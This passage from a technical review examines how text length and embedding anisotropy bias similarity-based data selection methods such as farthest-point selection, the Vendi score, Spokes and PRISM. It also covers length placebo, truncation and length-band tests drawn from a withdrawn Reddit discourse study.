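Farthest-point selection, also called greedy k-center, directly spreads out the selection. It starts with one item, then repeatedly adds the item that is farthest from its nearest selected neighbour. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses a version for labelled images that starts with the item nearest the centre of each class.

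This rule is particularly sensitive to length in the averaging model. Take a pool of unrelated texts, half with 10 tokens and half with 1,000, again with $r=20$:

| Pair | Expected cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Short and short | 0.67 |
| Short and long | 0.43 |
| Long and long | 0.02 |

If the first selected text is long, every short text is 0.43 away from it and every other long text is only 0.02 away, so the next choice is a short text. The remaining short texts are still at least 0.43 from everything selected, so the rule selects all of them before a second long text. After centring and renormalisation, all unrelated pairs would have an expected distance of 1, which would not favour either length.

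### The Vendi score

The Vendi score measures the diversity of a whole set instead of the distance between two items. For $n$ texts, the calculation has three steps:

1. Put the cosines of all pairs into an $n\times n$ matrix $K$.
2. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$, which add up to 1.
3. Compute $\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$.

The score is 1 if all the texts have the same embedding and $n$ if all the embeddings are at right angles to each other. The formula is the same as for effective rank, but the calculation doesn't subtract the mean, so an offset lowers the score.

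If 100 unrelated texts have equal length and every pair has the cosine that the averaging model predicts, their Vendi score is 39 at 10 tokens each, 3.3 at 100 tokens and 1.2 at 1,000. Subtracting the true mean would bring the score close to 100 in all three cases. Someone who uses the uncentred score to choose a varied dataset could therefore raise the score just by choosing shorter texts.

Lee and colleagues observed this preference in a real encoder. They used embeddings from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding to select a subset of DCLM with a high Vendi score. The selected texts averaged 827 tokens, compared with 1,230 for a random sample.

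To reduce the effect of length, they then cut every text to its first 768 tokens before computing its vector. This limit is close to the median length of 710 tokens in a random sample. The full documents selected this way averaged 1,136 tokens. The difference in average length from random selection fell from 403 tokens to 94, so most of the preference for short documents depended on the text beyond the first 768 tokens.

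The control doesn't fully isolate length, because it also removes the later text. About half of the documents were shorter than the limit and still differed in length. Lee and colleagues attribute the original preference to pooling, but Qwen3-Embedding uses the vector of an end marker, so averaging token vectors can't be the direct cause. Attention inside the model could have a similar effect.

### Spokes and gradient diversity

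Spokes measures diversity with gradients, partly because earlier work linked gradient diversity to better performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. The G-Vendi score is the Vendi score of the texts' loss gradients, with each gradient rescaled to norm one. Two texts count as different if training on them would change the model's parameters in different directions.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so Spokes gives each text a weight, repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the score, and keeps the texts with the largest weights. To save time, it uses gradients from only the last two layers of a small language model and compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection.

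A random sample of 500,000 DCLM documents had a G-Vendi score of 315. Spokes raised it by 489, while SemDeDup raised it by only 7. Optimising the embedding-based score brought little improvement. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradients capture finer differences between texts.

A very large offset is unlikely to explain the poor result for embeddings. Random samples had similar scores whether embeddings or gradients were used, and a score of 315 in 1,024 dimensions is possible only if the average cosine is below about 0.25. So the embeddings must have been fairly well spread out, and the selection still favoured short texts.

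With the same 768-token limit, the gradient method selected documents averaging 1,482 tokens, longer than those selected at random. Lee and colleagues think this reflects the real diversity of longer documents, since the limit applied to every text. But a 200-token document still gave the model less text than a 768-token one, so length could have influenced the gradients too.

To test the selections, they trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

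| Training data | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| SemDeDup | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Spokes, diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality filter only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Spokes, diversity and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Selecting for diversity alone gained at most half a point, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs, so these gains could be due to chance. Combining diversity with quality did better on both corpora. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the subset selected with embeddings, so there is no evidence on whether its shorter texts made it worse for training.

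### PRISM and the argument for centring

*PRISM* (Bi, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about anisotropy in data selection. It argues that earlier methods for selecting image-text data are inefficient because they ignore anisotropy, and that centring is enough to fix the problem.

They start from LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes images as input. Its image embeddings have a mean far from zero, while its text embeddings are much better centred. In a sample of 500 images of book covers, the mean accounted for 97 percent of the average squared norm. PRISM then selects examples in four steps:

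1. Average the vectors of each image's tokens after the model's first layer.
2. Subtract the mean over the whole dataset and rescale each residual to norm one.
3. Compute each image's redundancy score, which is its average cosine with all the other images.
4. Keep the 30 percent of image examples with the lowest scores, along with all the text-only examples.

The resulting dataset has 250,557 examples, about 38 percent of the original. A model trained on it reached 101.7 percent of the performance of a model trained on the full dataset, averaged over several benchmarks, compared with 93.2 percent for random selection. The scores take little compute, and selection and training together took 29.5 GPU-hours, compared with 94 for training on the full dataset.

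The theoretical argument is weaker than these results. Bi and colleagues show that when the mean $\mu$ is much larger than the residuals, all cosines are close to 1. They conclude that methods based on raw distances, such as farthest-point selection, can't find a varied subset. But their own approximation is

$$\cos(x_i,x_j)\approx1-\frac{\|\delta_i'-\delta_j'\|^2}{2\|\mu\|^2},$$

where $\delta_i'$ is the part of item $i$'s residual perpendicular to the mean. A larger distance between residuals always gives a lower cosine, so cosine still ranks the pairs by residual distance. Farthest-point selection only compares distances, and it makes the same choices if all of them shrink by the same factor. High similarity is compression and doesn't make the method fail. The method can still make poor choices if some residuals are long for reasons unrelated to content, as in the example with short and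 long texts.

There is a further problem with the redundancy score. Write each full residual as $\rho_i g_i$, where $\rho_i$ is its norm and $g_i$ is a unit vector. With $N$ images, the score is

$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}g_i\cdot g_j=\frac{N\,g_i\cdot\bar g-1}{N-1},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the unit vectors. Exact centring means that $\sum_j\rho_jg_j=0$. If all residuals have the same norm, the unit vectors also add up to zero, so $\bar g=0$ and every image gets the same score, $-1/(N-1)$. The ranking therefore depends entirely on differences in residual norm. With $\bar\rho$ for the average norm,

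$$\bar g=\frac1N\sum_j\left(1-\frac{\rho_j}{\bar\rho}\right)g_j,$$

so an image scores high if it points in the same direction as images with small residuals.

PRISM's score can still detect some redundancy, because a large group of similar images pulls the mean towards itself and so has small residuals. Suppose a dataset has 90 copies of one image and 10 of another. The first 90 each score 0.80 and the other 10 each score −0.82, so PRISM correctly identifies the larger group as redundant. But it would keep all 10 copies of the second image, since they have the lowest scores. With 50 copies of each, all 100 would score −0.01, and the score couldn't identify any duplicates. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures similarity to the whole dataset, not to close neighbours, and describe this as intentional.

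PRISM's lead over random selection also has a puzzling feature. Bi and colleagues trained models on images with intermediate and high redundancy scores as a comparison. Applying the paper's formula for relative performance to those results gives the two middle rows of this table:

| Image examples selected | Performance relative to full data |
|---|---|
| Random | 93.2% |
| Highest redundancy scores | 97.7% |
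| Intermediate redundancy scores | 98.8% |
| Lowest redundancy scores (PRISM) | 101.7% |

A random sample did worse than even the most redundant group, although it contains images from all three groups and should perform about as well as they do. Bi and colleagues took some of their baseline results from earlier papers, and differences in set-up could explain the discrepancy. The comparison between low and high scores is more reliable and suggests a gain of about 4 points from choosing the less redundant images.

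Even that gain can't be attributed to centring. Bi and colleagues describe the direct test, which is to compute the same redundancy score without subtracting the mean, but they give no results for it.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to text. Every image gives the model the same number of tokens, so length can't cause differences in residual norm. In text, long or generic passages could have small residuals, and the score might then partly reflect length. When Bi and colleagues added the text prompts to the embeddings, performance fell from 101.7 to 97.8 percent. They suspect that the prompts' style and length added irrelevant variation.

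### Comparisons with random selection

Sam and colleagues found that data selected for diversity did better than random data in pretraining, which suggests that embedding geometry doesn't ruin diversity selection. They used five kinds of embedding to select about 200 billion tokens from the Pile, a mixed text corpus, and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each selection. The table gives the average over 23 benchmarks and three training runs.

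| Embedding used for selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 51.92 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 52.85 |
| BERT | 53.07 |
| Small language model, averaged input vectors | 53.13 |
| Gecko, a retrieval encoder | 53.30 |
| Small language model, averaged final hidden states | 53.83 |

All five embeddings beat random selection, even without Lambada, the benchmark that accounts for 28 to 59 percent of the gain, depending on the embedding. The averaged input vectors did better than two of the three off-the-shelf encoders even though they ignore word order and context, so a very simple embedding can be good enough to find redundant text.

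Sam and colleagues' experiment shows that embeddings can be useful for diversity selection, but it doesn't test raw embeddings of whole documents, where length or an offset would do most harm. They packed documents into sequences of 1,280 tokens, so the items they compared all had the same length. They also used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to 64 dimensions, then rescaled it to norm one. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean, in which case the embeddings were centred before rescaling.

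Random selection is hard to beat in other settings too. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two language models on subsets of three question-answering datasets. Five methods that select difficult examples often did no better than random selection. Pandia and colleagues attribute this to coverage. When they clustered the training data by embedding and compared each selection's distribution over the clusters with the full dataset's, random selections always matched best, and closer matches went with higher accuracy.

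They then built a selection method from the same idea. It makes as many clusters as there are examples to select and picks one at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this worked about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, an instruction-tuning collection covering many subjects, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied in one, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Selecting for coverage seems to help more when the pool is varied, since a small random sample may miss parts of it.

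The method uses the last token's raw, uncentred hidden state, so some gain is possible without correcting the geometry. But k-means tends to place more centres where embeddings are more spread out. If the embeddings of short texts are more spread out, the method would choose too many short texts. Pandia and colleagues did not report the lengths of the selected examples.

Liu and Han tested 11 selection methods on image datasets and counted the time spent selecting as well as training. At 16 budgets across two datasets, the best result always came from random selection, repeated random sampling or training on the full dataset. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled images, an embedding-based method called herding took 5.45 hours to select examples. Training on them gave 64.1 percent accuracy, compared with 65.8 percent for random selection and 66.2 percent for a shorter run on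 all the data that took nearly the same total time.

Some of these methods did beat random selection when Liu and Han compared subsets of equal size and ignored the computing time needed for selection. Herding beat random selection by more than 3 points on one dataset when it kept at most a tenth of the images. The computing time for selection also matters less in larger training runs. For D4's 6.7-billion-parameter model, computing the embeddings took about 888 GPU-hours, while the faster training saved about 4,300.

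## Testing whether text length drives a similarity result

Liu and Shu provide the most detailed test available of whether length explains a similarity result. Their study is about measuring online discourse, not selecting training data, but both involve comparing texts by cosine similarity, so people who select data can adapt the tests.

### A withdrawn finding about Reddit

*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdraws a claim Liu made three months earlier, that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT while progressive users did not. The data were six million comments from 2019 to 2025 in r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, two forums where users label their own politics. For each group and month, Liu averaged the cosine similarities between pairs of comments, using mean-pooled vectors from DeBERTa,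 a masked language model not trained for similarity. Among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives, the average fell until 2022 and then levelled off, which looked like a jump of 0.0081 in December 2022 relative to the earlier trend.

Over the same period, those users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that long. DeBERTa gives longer texts higher cosine similarities, so the shrinking comments looked like growing diversity, and the end of the shrinking looked like a sudden turn towards uniformity. Several statistical designs had supported the original claim, but they all used the same monthly averages and so shared the same error.

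### Truncation, a placebo and a simulation

Liu and Shu first took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and compared them at different lengths, cutting each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. From 10 to 150 words, the average cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 for DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 for BGE. For all-mpnet-base (mpnet), it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 without a steady trend. DeBERTa's increase is eight times the reported jump, so length could easily have produced that jump.

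A placebo test estimated how much of the effect was due to length. It replaced each comment in a sample of 915,225 with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. This keeps each month's mix of lengths but discards its topics, authors and politics. In the original sample, the jump was 0.0089 larger for the right-wing group than for the left-wing users of r/AskALiberal. Over 50 placebo runs, the difference averaged 0.0072, or 81 percent of the observed difference.

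The placebo comments were still real comments, and short ones may differ from long ones in content, for example by being mostly jokes or quick replies. Liu and Shu therefore ran a simulation that drew all its text from the same 8,000 comments, each at least 200 words long. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 of these comments and cut them to match the lengths of that month's real comments, so that only length differed systematically between months. The simulation reproduced 78 percent of the observed difference with DeBERTa and 96 percent with BGE. The observed difference with mpnet was much smaller, at 0.0031, and was also no larger than the simulated one.

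These percentages are imprecise because the observed difference of 0.0089 has a standard error of about 0.004. The time-series test also gives too many false positives. In simulations where lengths never changed, it found a significant jump in 10 to 15 percent of runs instead of the expected 5 percent. But the placebo and the simulation have different weaknesses, and both suggest that length explains most of the effect.

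### The share of the first direction

Liu and Shu also split the average cosine into contributions from perpendicular directions, ordered by their share of the embeddings' total squared size. The first direction contributed 99.9 percent of the average cosine for DeBERTa, 99.4 percent for BGE and 94.4 percent for mpnet.

A high share for the first direction is not, on its own, evidence about length. Without centring, this direction usually lies close to the mean embedding, whose squared norm is almost exactly the average cosine, so the share will be high for almost any encoder with a clear offset. Mpnet's share is 94.4 percent even though its cosines hardly change with text length.

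The first direction's monthly contribution correlated with average log length at 0.78 for DeBERTa and 0.88 for BGE. With DeBERTa, this direction accounted for 0.0065 of the 0.0089 difference between the groups, and the next four accounted for another 0.0022.

Centring did not remove the dependence on length. After Liu and Shu subtracted the corpus mean and renormalised, DeBERTa's average cosine for the truncated comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. As in the earlier example of chat messages and documents, subtracting a single mean did not centre the comments at every length.

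### The same error with growing texts

The second dataset contained 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites, posted between 2018 and early 2024. On two technical sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. The table gives the jump in average cosine similarity with DeBERTa, measured in standard deviations of each site's monthly series.

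| Site | Observed jump | Length placebo | Left after removing the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 1.62 | 1.90 | −0.32 |
| Unix & Linux | 1.63 | 2.09 | −0.05 |

Without the placebo, these results would suggest that ChatGPT made technical answers more alike. A change of only 6 words in average answer length coincided with a large apparent effect because the monthly series otherwise varied little.

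BGE's cosine similarities rose steeply with text length on Reddit but hardly changed on Stack Exchange. Those from mpnet fell slightly with length up to about 40 words. A truncation test on one collection therefore can't show how an encoder will behave on another.

### How centring can reverse a real effect

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned each writer access to no AI-generated ideas, one, or up to five. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the writers caused this.

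Liu and Shu computed new embeddings for the stories with their three encoders. With raw embeddings, stories from the AI-assisted one-idea group were more alike than unassisted stories under every encoder, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After Liu and Shu centred the embeddings on the mean of all the stories and renormalised them, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the unassisted ones, by 0.39 standard deviations with BGE, 0.30 with DeBERTa and 0.23 with mpnet.

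The reversal comes from short residuals. Suppose a group's mean lies at distance $c$ from the overall mean, and its stories scatter around the group mean with an average squared distance of $s^2$. Two stories from the group have only the displacement $c$ in common, so after centring and renormalisation their average cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+s^2}.$$

About two thirds of the stories came from the AI groups, so the overall mean lies about twice as close to the AI stories' mean as to the unassisted stories' mean. In this invented example, the overall mean has norm 20 and the displacements are perpendicular to it:

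| | Unassisted | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of group mean from overall mean, $c$ | 2 | 1 |
| Scatter within the group, $s^2$ | 16 | 9 |
| Average squared distance between two stories | 32 | 18 |
| Average raw cosine | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average cosine after centring and renormalising | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The AI-assisted stories are more alike by distance and by raw cosine. But scatter makes up 90 percent of their squared residuals, compared with 80 percent for the unassisted stories. Renormalisation scales the short residuals up to unit length, so the AI-assisted stories have lower cosines afterwards, even though they are more compact. In the real data, the AI-assisted stories' residuals were 0.31 to 0.61 standard deviations shorter than those of the unassisted stories.

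Liu and Shu measured the squared distance from each story to the mean of the others in its group. Centring without renormalisation can't change this distance, and the original effect reappeared at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. Length may still explain part of the effect, because the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer. With length controlled, the DeBERTa effect was 0.21 standard deviations and no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

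The same reversal could happen in a training pool where most texts come from one source.

### Comparing texts of similar length

Liu and Shu had more success with length bands. They divided the Reddit comments into five bands at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, averaged the raw cosines within each band, and weighted the five averages equally. The table shows the difference in jumps between the two political groups under several measures, in standard deviations of each monthly series.

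| Measure | DeBERTa | BGE | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 3.96 | 2.63 | 0.67 |
| Centred and renormalised | 8.87 | 3.28 | 1.59 |
| Centred and renormalised, within three length bands | 3.05 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Raw cosine, within five length bands | 1.09 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Within a band, length raises the cosines of all pairs by similar amounts. The bands have fixed weights, so a month doesn't get a lower average just because it has more short comments. The method also leaves the vectors unchanged, so there are no short residuals to inflate.

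The bands reduce the effect of length but don't remove it. Liu ran a length placebo on the banded measure and compared its monthly values with the observed ones for right-wing users of r/AskConservatives. The correlation for DeBERTa was 0.36, down from 0.97 with the original measure. It was 0.41 for BGE and 0.17 for mpnet. Lengths still vary within a band, especially in the top one, which has no upper limit. Narrower bands would reduce this variation but leave fewer texts in each.

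### Adapting the tests to a selection pool

The following tests are adapted from those of Liu and Shu, who did not apply theirs to data selection. Other researchers have used some similar checks there, often with methods that don't compare embeddings.

The simplest check is to compare the lengths of the selected texts with those of the rest of the pool. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for RDS+, random selection and a rule that takes the longest examples. Its pools contain long worked solutions written by a reasoning model. Each cell gives the average benchmark score, then the average number of tokens per selected example.

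| Subject | Random | RDS+ | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.0 (6,030) | 58.2 (8,520) | 58.7 (14,230) |
| Science | 46.3 (2,440) | 49.0 (3,980) | 47.6 (7,160) |
| Code | 17.5 (13,030) | 17.0 (8,600) | 15.0 (23,570) |

RDS+ chose longer examples than random selection in maths and science but shorter ones in code. In maths, choosing by length alone worked slightly better than RDS+, so length could account for all of RDS+'s gain there. Length is less likely to explain the gain in science, where choosing the longest examples worked less well than RDS+ despite providing far more tokens.

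Selected examples often differ in length from random ones, but this alone doesn't show that length caused the selection. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The preferred response was the shorter one in 80.6 percent of the pairs chosen by TracIn, a gradient-based method, compared with 39.9 percent of randomly chosen pairs. Quality filters also change the average length. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), random web texts averaged about 3,500 characters, while two widely used filters selected texts averaging 2,500 and 5,100.

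Truncation gives more direct evidence. One possible test is to embed the first 100 and first 500 tokens of long texts from the pool, then compare both versions with the real targets and with unrelated texts. If the longer version's similarity to the unrelated texts increases about as much as its similarity to the targets, the increase has little to do with relevance. For diversity selection, the user can cut all texts to one length and select again, as Lee and colleagues did for Spokes.

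It is better to build the placebo after selection, by replacing each selected text's vector with that of a random pool text of similar length. Shuffling all the pool's vectors within length bands before selection would not work, because the rule would pick the same vectors and therefore the same mix of lengths. Suppose the average cosine with the targets is 0.60 for a random set, 0.80 for the selection and 0.75 for the placebo. Length then accounts for three quarters of the selection's advantage in cosine, though not necessarily in training value.

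Another test is to replace the targets with unrelated texts of the same lengths. If the selection barely changes, the targets' content has little influence on it. This could be because of length or because some generic texts are close to everything, so the user should also check the lengths of the texts that appear in both selections.

Anyone selecting within length bands must decide how many texts to take from each. Matching the pool's proportions removes any overall preference for length, while matching the targets' proportions keeps a preference that the task may justify. For duplicate removal, each band can have its own threshold, based on the cosines of unrelated texts in that band. Pairs from different bands also need thresholds, or the search will miss excerpts of longer documents.

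Regression is an alternative to bands. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used it to correct a method that selects reasoning examples by the average log probability of their tokens. The first token of a reasoning step tends to have a low probability, so examples with longer steps, and hence a smaller share of first tokens, score higher. They estimated how strongly this share affects the score, then subtracted that effect. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 47.5 across benchmarks after training on 4,000 responses to maths problems selected this way, compared with 36.5 for the best earlier method of this kind.

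That result suggests that correcting a length bias can improve training, but the correction also drew examples more evenly from four source models, which could explain part of the gain. It also matters which length is measured, since total response length had a much weaker effect than step length.

Repeating the selection with another encoder helps test for a length effect if the two encoders respond differently to length in the candidate pool. If an encoder whose cosine similarities barely change under truncation also selects long texts, the selection is more likely to reflect content.

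### A length-matched random set

These checks don't test whether the selected examples are better for training than others of the same length. To test that, the user can train one model on the selection and another on a random set with the same distribution of lengths, then compare the two models.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADS*, ran a length control for a method that selects instructions by the neurons they activate in a language model rather than by cosine similarity. MADS chose 15 percent of 52,002 examples. The instructions it chose averaged 29 tokens, compared with 17 and 14 for two other selection methods. Bai and colleagues then drew a random set with the same distribution of instruction lengths and trained Llama-2-7B on each set.

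| Benchmark | Full dataset | Length-matched random | MADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.40 | 46.08 | 47.46 |
| GSM8K | 18.65 | 16.91 | 19.71 |
| HellaSwag | 81.25 | 81.41 | 81.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.06 | 58.26 | 57.16 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.18 | 58.86 | 56.86 |
| HumanEval | 15.61 | 17.32 | 18.05 |
| Average relative improvement | | 2.28% | 5.10% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that MADS selects better examples, not just longer ones. They measure the average relative improvement across benchmarks, and the random set achieved less than half of the improvement that MADS did. But this measure gives extra weight to benchmarks with low scores, such as HumanEval, where a gain of 2.4 points counts as 16 percent. In points, the average gain over the full dataset was 1.4 for MADS and 1.1 for the random set, and the random set did better than MADS on three of the six benchmarks.

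The comparison also lacks an ordinary random set of the same size. Without one, it is unclear whether the length-matched random set's gain came from longer instructions or from training on fewer examples. The matching covered only the instructions, so the responses, which usually make up most of the training text, could still have differed in length.
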